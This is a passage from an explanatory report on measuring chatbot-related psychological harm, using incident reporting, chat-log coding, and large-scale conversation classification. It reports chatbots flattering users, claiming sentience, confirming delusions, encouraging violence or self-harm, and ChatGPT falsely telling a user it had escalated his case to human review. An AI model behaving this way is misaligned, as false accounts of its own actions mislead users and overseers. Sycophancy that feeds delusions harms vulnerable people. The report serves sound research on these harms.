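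Asking every patient the same questions would remove part of the problem. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* proposes that clinicians ask about a patient's use of AI, the reasons for it, attachment, reality and risk, and the effect on daily functioning. If a clinic adopted such questions, its recorded cases would rise sharply in the first year even if nothing had changed for its patients, so researchers would have to treat the years before and after as separate series.

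### Borrowing a method from drug safety

Drug regulators have long worked with reports that are incomplete and unevenly collected. They rarely know how many people took a drug, so they compare reports about one product with reports about others. The *reporting odds ratio* measures whether a given problem makes up an unusually large share of one product's reports. It divides the odds that a report about that product mentions the problem by the same odds for all other products.

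Suppose that a regulator holds 1,400 complaints about companion apps. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Reports of dependence | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One app | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| All other apps | 60 | 1,140 | 1,200 |

The odds are 40 ÷ 160, or 0.25, for the one app and 60 ÷ 1,140, or about 0.053, for the rest. Dividing the first by the second gives a reporting odds ratio of 4.75. The 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, runs from about 3.1 to 7.3. Drug-safety teams often treat a ratio as worth investigating when the whole interval lies above 1, as it does here.

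Publicity alone could produce a ratio of 4.75, so the ratio does not show that the app is 4.75 times as likely to cause dependence. The app might originally have had eight reports of dependence alongside its 160 other reports, giving it a ratio of 0.95, slightly better than its rivals. If a television documentary then featured a user who could not give the app up, 32 viewers who had felt the same way for months might decide to complain. The ratio would rise to 4.75, although nobody's experience of the app had changed.

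The ratio can also fall when the harm has not changed. If a billing error brought in 160 extra complaints about money, the ratio would drop from 4.75 to about 2.4, even though the same 40 people were still dependent. An investigator would therefore check when each problem began as well as when it was reported, and recalculate the ratio using only reports from before the documentary. If the ratio stayed high, publicity would be a weaker explanation, and the investigator would next examine the individual cases to judge what caused them.

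### What a useful report contains

Drug regulators generally accept a report as valid only if it includes an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect drug and an adverse event. A report about a chatbot needs more information, because companies change the model behind a product without renaming the product, and the harm may build up over months.

| Field | Why investigators need it |
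|---|---|
| Product, model version and dates of use | A fault may belong to one version that the company has since replaced |
| Settings, such as a persona, voice or memory | Two people using the same app may meet very different human-like cues |
| How often and how long the person used it, and how this changed | A crisis after two days needs a different explanation from one after six months |
| Why the person used it, and how they regarded it | Someone who needs it for work differs from someone attached to it |
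| What happened, when it began and how severe it was | Symptoms that began before the first conversation did not start because of it |
| Earlier illness, medication, drug use and recent losses | These are the main rival explanations |
| What happened when the person stopped or started again | Improvement after stopping is a clue, though people also recover by themselves |
| The chat log, or the name of whoever holds it | Memory and excerpts can both mislead |
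| Who is reporting, what prompted them and where else they have reported | This exposes duplicates and the effect of publicity |

Few complainants could fill in every row. Users often don't know which model version they used, but the company does, so a good system would let the company add it. A long form would also put off distressed people, so a short first report with permission to follow up would probably bring in more cases.

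### What the law requires companies to report

Legal reporting duties could fill some of these gaps, but the current ones are poorly suited to interaction harms. The European Union's AI Act has two provisions on serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to a person's health. One of them, Article 73, applies to providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. They must report an incident once they have established that the system caused it or was reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of it, or 10 days if someone has died. An ordinary companion chatbot usually falls outside Article 73 because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes areas such as hiring and credit but not companionship. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to as late as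 December 2027 for the listed uses.

Article 55 matters more for chatbots. Since August 2025, it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act regards as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that this duty falls on providers, not deployers. If a small company builds a companion app on another firm's model, that firm must report serious incidents involving the app but may never hear about them. No rule requires the authorities to combine or publish these reports, so researchers may never see them. Emotional dependence would count as a serious incident only if it led to something as grave as serious harm to health.

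In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act require a handful of leading developers to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control over a model. Neither law requires them to report a user's breakdown. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required incident reports specific to AI as of May 2026.

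The law closest to this subject is California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which are systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. They must also tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year and what procedures they have for responding to suicidal thoughts.

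As of December 2026, no operator has had to file such a report. The counts will be hard to interpret because referrals can rise when more users are in crisis, when the app gains users or when the operator gets better at detecting distress. Dividing by the number of users would correct for the app's growth but not for better detection. The law does not require any count of dependence or delusions. It lets people harmed by a violation sue for damages, which may reveal more cases and will also add lawsuits, and news about them, to the incident databases.

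## Analysing the chat logs of people who report harm

Incident reports and lawsuits rarely contain whole conversations, but complete chat logs show what a person and a chatbot wrote to each other in the months before anyone noticed a problem. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Their conversations showed signs of a *delusional spiral*, a long series of exchanges in which user and chatbot build up and reinforce false beliefs. Some users came to believe that they had made great discoveries in physics, and others that the chatbot was conscious.

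### Collecting the logs

Many of the 19 came from the Human Line Project support group. Others answered an online survey or came through journalists who had investigated their stories. Together they supplied 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

One person supplied 121,415 of the messages, almost a third of the total, while five people supplied one conversation each. Percentages based on all the messages together would mostly describe a few very heavy users, so the researchers usually calculated a rate for each person and averaged the 19 rates. By that method, chatbots expressed romantic interest in 9.1% of their messages, compared with about 21% when all the messages are pooled.

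Even an official export is an incomplete record of what the user saw. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree, adding a branch whenever the user edits a message or asks for a different reply. The researchers kept one branch, normally the one the user ended on. If someone rejected three sceptical replies before getting an enthusiastic one, the analysed log would show only the enthusiastic reply.

### Writing the codebook

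A *codebook* is a set of written definitions for deciding which messages get which label, or code. Five researchers read the only three complete logs they had at the time, plus samples from every log, and listed the themes they noticed. With guidance from a psychiatrist on the team, they added others from psychiatric rating scales, which brought the total to 53 draft codes. They then labelled some messages by hand, had a language model label the same ones, and rewrote the definitions that had caused disagreements. After three rounds they had 28 codes, covering delusions, relationships, mental health, harm to oneself or others, and *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of merit.

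The wording of a definition can affect the findings. The code for claims of sentience includes "I love you" but not "I understand what you are saying". Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience within the next three messages. But a chatbot message that says "I love you" gets both the romance code and the sentience code, so the definitions account for part of this link.

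### Labelling the messages and checking the labels

There were too many messages (391,562) to check by hand against 28 codes, so the researchers used an *LLM annotator*, a language model that labels messages according to written definitions. For each code, it read a message and the three before it, gave a reason, quoted the relevant words and scored the match from 0 to 10. A score of seven or more counted as a match for most codes. The cutoff was nine for the codes about harm and a few others, which reduces false alarms but misses more real cases.

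The researchers tested the annotator on 560 messages, 20 for each code. Half were messages the annotator had flagged, and half were chosen at random. Three members of the team labelled each message without seeing the annotator's answer, and the majority label counted as correct.

| | People found a match | People found no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator found a match | 183 | 116 | 299 |
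| Annotator found no match | 8 | 253 | 261 |
| Total | 191 | 369 | 560 |

The annotator and the people agreed on 436 of the 560 messages, or 77.9%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The annotator found a match in 53% of messages and the people in 34%, so labelling at random at those rates would have produced agreement on 48.9% of messages. The actual agreement was 28.9 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 51.1, which gives a kappa of 0.566. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

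The human labellers agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.613 on a version of kappa for three or more labellers. Agreement was low partly because it is often hard to tell whether a message expresses a delusion or a metaphor. All the labellers had co-written the study and knew the codebook well, so outsiders might have agreed less.

Most of the annotator's errors were false positives, which kappa does not show. It applied a code wrongly 116 times and missed one only eight times. Among the 280 random messages, it found 49 matches, while the people found 25. The study's percentages are therefore probably too high overall, but some codes are much more reliable than others.

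| Code | Average share of that speaker's messages | Flagged test messages that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot overstates or misdescribes its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User expresses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
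| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

These test samples are small, but they suggest that the 21.2% figure for claims of sentience is fairly reliable and that the 37.5% figure for grand significance could be far too high.

For the two most sensitive user codes, two researchers read every message that the annotator had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of 133 flagged for violent thoughts (62%). Without this check, the study would have overstated the number of messages expressing violent thoughts by more than half. Text such as song lyrics or other people's words is easy to mistake for a user's own intentions.

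Checking flagged messages reveals false alarms but not missed cases. Users sent roughly 181,000 messages, and some may have referred to suicide in euphemisms that the annotator did not recognise. If it missed one message in every 10,000, there would be about 18 more in addition to the 69. To estimate how many it missed, researchers would need to read a large random sample of unflagged messages, preferably from conversations in which the user was already distressed.

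### What the logs showed

Chatbots showed sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages. This count includes ordinary encouragement such as "You're on the right track", which may be deserved, so some of these messages may not have been flattery. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and all expressed affection for it.

The finding about romance has attracted particular attention. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This comes from a regression, a method that estimates how one quantity varies with others:

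log(messages remaining) = a + b × (1 if the message is romantic, otherwise 0) + c × (fraction of the conversation completed)

The important number is b. Because the formula uses a logarithm, a b of 0.69 would mean that twice as many messages followed a romantic message as followed another message at the same relative position.

Comparing messages at the same relative position doesn't separate cause from effect, because at any given fraction of a conversation, more remaining messages means a longer conversation. The halfway point leaves 200 messages in a 400-message conversation and 50 in a 100-message one. The result therefore means roughly that romantic messages appear in conversations more than twice as long as others.

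That could happen even if romance had no effect on use. If users and chatbots never became romantic before message 150, for example, only conversations that lasted that long could contain romance. Lonely users might also both write for longer and be more romantic. The regression did not adjust for differences between people, although its margins of error allowed for each person having sent many messages. A better analysis would compare conversations by the same person that all reached message 150, with and without romance. Even then, the person's mood at the time could explain both the romance and the length.

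Two of the published figures appear in different versions. The first is how often chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence after users expressed violent thoughts. They did so within the next three messages in 33.3% of cases, and discouraged violence in 16.7%. One sentence in the March 2026 preprint instead gives 17% for encouragement, which looks like the discouragement figure in the wrong place. The researchers' online summary, which cites the published conference paper, gives 33.3%.

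Even the 33.3% is uncertain. Only two of the 19 users sent five or more of the 82 violent messages, so the figure describes very few people. The researchers checked all the users' violent messages by hand, but not all the chatbots' replies. In the 560-message test, people confirmed only three of the ten replies that the annotator had flagged as facilitating violence. The annotator may do better on replies that follow a real threat, but someone should read those replies before anyone relies on the percentage.

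The other discrepancy is the number of users who expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, which the preprint gives as both 19 and 15. Fifteen users had at least five flagged messages, while 19 seems to count everyone with at least one. A quarter of flagged messages of this kind failed the human check, so a single one is weak evidence and 15 is the safer figure. The online summary also uses 15.

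### Who influences whom

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the order of messages in the same 19 people's logs to study how delusions spread between user and chatbot. An experiment that deliberately led people into delusions would be unethical, so they built a statistical model that predicts whether the next message will express a delusion. In the model, each earlier delusional message raises the odds, and its influence fades with every turn. The model fitted the data much better when it allowed the chatbot's messages to influence the user's.

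Users had a strong effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest overall effect on what it wrote later, which took two and a half turns to halve. On average, those messages roughly tripled the odds of another delusional message. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing both whether a chatbot avoids endorsing delusions and whether it can recover after endorsing one.

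Showing that one message predicts the next is weaker evidence of causation than changing the chatbot's replies and measuring the effect. When a conversation stays on one topic for an hour, each message can appear to cause the next even if it doesn't. The annotator may strengthen this appearance because it labels each message using the previous three as context, and a delusion in those could make it more likely to label the next message as delusional.

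### One million-word transcript

*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses one man's conversations with ChatGPT, which run to more than a million words. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had permission from the user, Allan Brooks. In May 2025 the chatbot convinced Brooks that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. According to Fortune (2025), Brooks had no history of mental illness and stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from Google's chatbot, Gemini.

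Adler could check the transcript against events outside it. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI, the chatbot told him it had escalated the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team himself, and its first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. An annotator that reads four messages at a time could not have established that the chatbot's claim was false or that the company's reply did not address his concern.

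Adler also ran automated classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT. In a sample of 200 messages, Futurism reported, they flagged "unwavering agreement" in more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages and affirmation of Brooks's uniqueness in more than 90%. Judging how unusual these rates are would require running the same classifiers on other people's conversations, because ChatGPT may have agreed almost as often with users who were doing something ordinary, such as planning a holiday.

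### Harmful behaviour in companion apps

Screenshots that users post online can cover far more people, though in much less depth. For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), Zhang, Li and colleagues collected 35,390 excerpts of conversations with the companion app Replika, which 10,149 users had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. Two researchers coded a random sample of 2,000. Their first codebook listed outcomes such as emotional harm and financial loss, but it missed problems specific to relationships, such as manipulation and infidelity. They rewrote it to classify the chatbot's harmful behaviour instead, and identified 13 kinds in six categories.

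| Category | Share of harmful excerpts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Sexual advances after the user says no |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Ignoring a user's distress, or "cheating" on them |
| False or misleading information | 18.7% | Saying that the Earth is flat |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Calling the user a failure |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Encouraging drug use |
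| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Implying that it watches the user |

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the chatbot's part in each exchange into four roles. The chatbot is a perpetrator if it starts and carries out the harmful behaviour, and an instigator if it pushes the user towards it. If the user starts the behaviour, the chatbot is a facilitator if it takes part and an enabler if it only encourages the user. These roles can help developers choose a remedy, since stopping unprompted sexual advances is a different problem from refusing a request for help with self-harm.

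The percentages describe what people chose to post. A popular challenge on the forum was to give Replika a virtual gun and see what it did, which probably added to the count of antisocial behaviour. GPT-4o labelled the remaining 33,390 excerpts and found harm in about 30% of them, compared with 23% in the random sample coded by people. The difference is too large to be chance, so GPT-4o probably found too much harm as well.

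The taxonomy and the 28 codes have little in common, mainly because of how the researchers found their material. Replika users posted replies that shocked or amused them. Someone in a delusional spiral is more likely to be pleased by the chatbot's replies, and has no reason to post them as a complaint. The student who gave up her weekly dinner might never have received a message that fitted any of Zhang's categories. A developer who monitored only for abuse and harassment would miss both her case and Brooks's.

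### A comparison group

Logs from harmed users can show how a spiral unfolds, but they cannot show how common spirals are or which chatbot behaviours lead to them. All 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study felt affection for the chatbot, but so do many people who come to no harm. A *case-control study* would compare people who came to harm with similar people who did not. It could work like this:

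1. Define a case by something that happened outside the chat, such as a hospital admission or a lost job, and interview the person and a relative to find out when the first signs appeared.
2. For each case, find four people of similar age and psychiatric history who started using the same product at about the same time and used it about as much in their first month. Invite them to a study of chatbot use in general, so that the invitation does not attract people worried about harm.
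3. Cut all five logs off at the same point. If the first signs appeared on day 90, keep only the first 89 days of each log.
4. Mix the logs together, so that neither the annotator nor the people checking it know who came to harm.
5. Compare how many people in each group encountered a given behaviour before the cutoff.

The cutoff is essential because conversations during a delusion are bound to contain more delusional messages. It also matters that people are matched on their first month of use rather than their total use. If declarations of love make people use a chatbot more and heavy use then harms them, matching on total use would hide the effect under study.

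Such a study would need far more than 19 cases. Suppose a chatbot had claimed sentience to 11 of 19 harmed users and 23 of 76 comparison users before the cutoff. The odds of such a claim would be about 3.2 times as high among the harmed users, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.1 to 8.9, so the true difference could be trivial or very large. With ten times as many people and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 2.3 to 4.4. Even then, the study would need to record who brought up sentience first, because people who are already becoming unwell may press a chatbot to say that it is conscious.

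### Consent, other people and care for donors

People who donate their chat logs share very private writing. All the participants in Mehta and colleagues' study gave informed consent. The website of SPIRALS, the research group behind the Stanford studies, asks people to describe a harmful experience and makes sharing transcripts optional. But someone still in a delusional spiral might donate a log because they think it proves a great discovery, and regret it later. Researchers could ask such donors to confirm their consent after a few weeks, and let them withdraw at any time before the data is released. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, so someone else had to decide whether to share that log.

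Replika users who posted screenshots on Reddit had not agreed to take part in research. Zhang and colleagues had approval from their university's ethics board, and they altered the examples they published to protect those users.

Donors also cannot consent for the other people in their logs. The student told her chatbot about a quarrel with her flatmate, who never agreed to be in a dataset. Asking everyone mentioned in thousands of messages would be impractical and would reveal to them what the donor had said. Researchers therefore have to protect these people in other ways, mainly by removing identifying details and limiting who can read the text.

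For DelusionEval, the later test built from these logs, Moore and colleagues used software to replace names and other identifying details with invented ones. Eight researchers then read the excerpts to remove what the software had missed. They could do this reliably for excerpts of up to 20 messages, but not for much longer ones, which they did not release. Stanford University's *DelusionEval Controlled Data Use Agreement* (2026) forbids users to try to identify anyone, to pass the data on, or to link it to other sources in ways that could identify someone. It also requires them to report leaks. Mehta and colleagues were more cautious and planned to release only the yes-or-no labels, so other researchers will be able to rerun the team's statistics but not check whether the labels are right.

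Removing names does little to protect people whose stories have already been in the newspapers. A reader may be able to identify someone by matching a published summary of their delusion to a journalist's account, and a flatmate could recognise a quarrel without any names. Researchers can reduce this risk by leaving out unusual details and showing donors any passage they plan to quote.

Donors may also need support. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people about their experiences, and some had lost sleep or money or found their relationships under strain. Rereading the messages could be painful for them, so researchers should let people donate an export without going through it first. Donors who want to remove passages should be able to, as long as the researchers record how much is missing. Before anyone sends anything, researchers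 also need to decide who will contact a donor if a recent message suggests that the person is in danger, and tell donors about this.

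## Estimating how common a problem is from large sets of conversations

The 19 logs in Moore and colleagues' study show how a delusional spiral unfolds, but not whether it happens to one user in a hundred or one in a million. To find out, researchers need a sample of everybody's conversations, including the dull ones. The companies that run chatbots hold those conversations, and their users did not write them for strangers to read. The companies therefore use language models to do most of the reading, usually in five steps:

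1. **Sample.** Draw conversations at random from a fixed period.
2. **Screen.** Use a small, cheap model to discard conversations that are clearly irrelevant, such as requests to fix computer code.
3. **Label.** Have a stronger LLM annotator rate the rest against written definitions.
4. **Aggregate.** Show analysts only counts and descriptions of groups, so that nobody reads a private chat.
5. **Validate.** Compare the annotator's labels with human labels on conversations that users have agreed to share.

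### Grouping conversations with Clio

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built a system called Clio for this purpose (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. A second model converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and an algorithm called k-means uses these numbers to sort the summaries into clusters. Another model then writes a title and description for each cluster, based on a sample of its summaries.

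Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. A final model checks the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This figure does not show how well a model can label harm, because recognising that a conversation is about cooking is much easier than recognising that the user is becoming dependent on the AI.

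The minimum cluster size also hides rare events, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. To measure the rate of a rare harm, researchers have to label conversations one by one. They can then use Clio to describe the ones they flagged.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Who's in Charge?* They regard a person as disempowered if her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, so they measured disempowerment *potential*, which is whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these outcomes.

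They sampled 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. The screening model kept 110,233 of them, or about 7%. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of distortion and four *amplifying factors*, which are conditions that the researchers expected to make disempowerment more likely. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| What the annotator rated | What a severe case looks like | Moderate | Severe |
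|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user relies on the chatbot for moral judgements | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability (amplifying factor) | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
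| Attachment (amplifying factor) | The user's sense of identity depends on the chatbot | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency (amplifying factor) | The user cannot get through the day without the chatbot | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection (amplifying factor) | The user submits to the chatbot as a master or god | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Conversations with more severe amplifying factors more often had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. This is probably partly because the definitions overlap and the same annotator rated both from the same text. For example, a user who asks the chatbot whether to shower or eat first fits the descriptions of both reliance (an amplifying factor) and action distortion (a type of disempowerment potential).

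About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. An average for a product used mainly for coding is therefore a poor guide to the risk in a companion app.

In conversations with reality distortion, the chatbot more often agreed with beliefs the user already held than made things up. This distortion usually grew as the conversation went on, while the other two kinds were more stable. In those, users kept returning for moral verdicts on a partner or messages to send, and usually accepted what the chatbot gave them. The student who asks a chatbot how to answer her friends' messages might count as a mild case of action distortion.

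### User ratings and the trend over time

Claude's users can give a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. This held for all three kinds of distortion.

The pattern was different where the text suggested that the harm had actually happened. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it, but stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. Ratings also fell below average when value judgements appeared to have changed, but this result is weaker because the researchers had found no confirmed example on which to test the annotator.

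A company that trained a model to earn more thumbs up could therefore make these problems worse. The researchers also tested a *preference model*, which scores replies during training by how likely people are to prefer them, on replies to 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering behaviour. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change the share that were disempowering. Ordinary training may therefore fail to remove the behaviour, though the researchers found no sign in this test that such training strongly encourages it.

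To look for a trend, the researchers used more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary ones. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic's release of new models shortly before then is unlikely to explain the increase alone, because the share rose over several months.

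Rated conversations are a poor basis for measuring a trend because the people who choose to rate may change. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, users have less reason to complain about faulty code, so personal conversations become a larger share of those rated. The researchers found that conversations about high-risk topics became more common, but this doesn't fully explain the increase in disempowerment potential, which also rose within those topics.

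### Correcting for the annotator's mistakes

When a problem is rare, even a very accurate annotator can be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Its accuracy depends on two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of other conversations that it correctly leaves unflagged. The observed rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

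Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting the last term from both sides and dividing gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a company labels one million conversations, of which 0.1% have the problem. The annotator has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity.

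| | Problem present | Problem absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 999 | 1,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 998,001 | 998,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 47% of the flags are correct, and the observed rate of 0.19% is almost twice the true rate. The correction recovers the true rate of (0.001899 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.000899 / 0.899 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

But the correction works only if the company knows the specificity very precisely. Suppose it is really 99.8%. False alarms double to 1,998, and the total number of flags rises to 2,898. If the company still puts 99.9% into the formula, it gets a corrected rate of 0.21%, more than twice the true rate. If instead the specificity really is 99.9% and the company assumes 99.8%, the corrected rate comes out slightly below zero.

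Telling these two specificities apart requires reading many conversations. In 10,000 conversations without the problem, the annotator would raise about 10 false alarms at 99.9% specificity and about 20 at 99.8%. In Sharma and colleagues' far smaller test, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, for 350 ratings in total. The annotator matched the person's rating exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Neither figure is a sensitivity or a specificity, and even a perfect score on 50 conversations would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 6%.

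Errors of a single severity level could greatly distort the count of severe cases. Moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe, so if the annotator had rated one in ten moderate conversations as severe, those errors would make up about half of the severe cases. The study also contains direct evidence of false alarms. In many of the conversations flagged for authority projection, the user had told the chatbot to call the user "Master", which is the reverse of what the definition describes.

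The screening model introduced errors in the other direction. In a separate test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full annotator would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The figure of 1 in 1,300 is therefore best read as a rough estimate, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

A company could avoid estimating specificity by having reviewers read some of the flagged conversations. In the example above, if the reviewers read 200 of the 1,899 flagged conversations and found that about 95 were flagged correctly, the company could estimate that between 770 and 1,030 of all the flags were correct. It would still need to estimate how many cases the annotator had missed.

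Validating an annotator on typical conversations would mean reading private chats, which the procedure is meant to avoid. Companies therefore validate on conversations that users have shared, but these are not typical. Sharma and colleagues' screening model kept about 22% of rated conversations, compared with 7% of ordinary ones, so an annotator's accuracy on rated conversations may not hold for ordinary ones. A company could instead ask a random sample of users in advance for permission to have people read their chats, although those who agreed might differ from those who refused.

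### Why a few users account for so much

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined automated labelling with a survey and an analysis of heavy users. The team, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, wrote 25 classifiers for signs of emotional engagement, such as a user seeking support or a chatbot using a pet name. Five broad classifiers, including ones for loneliness and dependence, ran first. The other 20 ran only if a related broad one had found something. This saved money, but if the broad classifiers missed a case, the other 20 never checked it.

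The researchers ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They compared heavy users, who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day, with a random sample of other voice users.

Even among about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English, most triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a small number of people did so in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most heavy users triggered the classifiers about as often as before or less often, while a small group triggered them more and more often.

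This clustering has several plausible explanations. Lonely or distressed people have more reason to seek emotional conversations. A chatbot that remembers earlier exchanges may carry their tone into the next one, and people who find the conversations comforting are likely to come back. The researchers could not separate these explanations because they knew little about the users' lives and could not tell whether a change came from the model or from something like a bereavement.

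At a given rate, the number of people a problem affects depends heavily on whether it is concentrated among certain users. Suppose that 1 in 1,300 conversations has a severe problem and that everyone has 20 conversations a month. If the problem occurs at random, about 1.5% of users will encounter it that month, nearly all of them only once. If it occurs only among people for whom half of all conversations are affected, about 0.15% of users will encounter it, each about ten times. Both patterns would call for a general fix to the model, but the second would also call for a way to notice and help particular people.

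The rate per conversation cannot distinguish these patterns, nor can it be compared directly with a rate per user, such as OpenAI's 0.15% of weekly users for suicidal planning or intent. Choosing conversations at random gives heavy users more weight, while choosing one conversation per user weights everyone equally but will usually miss a problem that occurs in only a few of a person's conversations.

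Classifying messages one at a time can also make long conversations look worse than short ones, even if they are harmless. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 1,000 and a single flag marks the whole conversation, a 10-message conversation has about a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 300-message conversation has about a 26% chance. Phang and colleagues warn about this bias, and for the main ChatGPT data they had the model judge each conversation as a whole.

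The survey offered a check on the classifiers. It drew 4,076 responses, and about 400 respondents had enough conversations in English to analyse. Among them, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers for affection and support-seeking more often. This suggests that the classifiers detect a real difference between users, but it does not show that those users were worse off. People who answer a pop-up survey also may not be typical.

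The researchers also found that most classifiers fired 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text ones. The companion trial by Fang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice makes people more emotional. The difference may instead arise because people who want an emotional conversation prefer to speak.

### How the definition changes the rate

For *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Anthropic used Clio to analyse about 4.5 million conversations from two weeks in April 2025. It classed 2.9% as *affective*, meaning personal exchanges in which the user had an emotional or psychological need, such as wanting advice about a relationship or relief from loneliness. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

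These figures depend heavily on what Anthropic left out. It excluded requests to write stories and other content, counted roleplay only if the user had sent at least four messages, and did not study delusions or extreme use. Some of these choices are sensible, since someone who wants help with a novel is not necessarily seeking comfort. Anthropic also trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay, so a low rate of companionship on Claude does not show that companionship is rare on services designed for it.

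Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes a test of the annotator in which three people labelled 100 shared conversations and agreed with it on the type of conversation 84% of the time. It also reports that no affective category averaged more than 1.15 sampled conversations per user. Anthropic reasonably concludes that a few heavy users did not account for the results, but with so few conversations from each person, the sample could not show who was becoming dependent.

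Anthropic also found that users' messages became slightly more positive between the start and end of a conversation, and called the lack of clear negative spirals reassuring. But this is weak evidence against some interaction harms. People often begin with a problem and then discuss it more calmly, which would produce the same result even if the conversation hadn't helped them. More importantly, users may be delighted when a chatbot confirms their delusions. The annotator was instructed to ignore the subject and rate only the emotion, so a message about feeling peace at the thought of death would count as positive.

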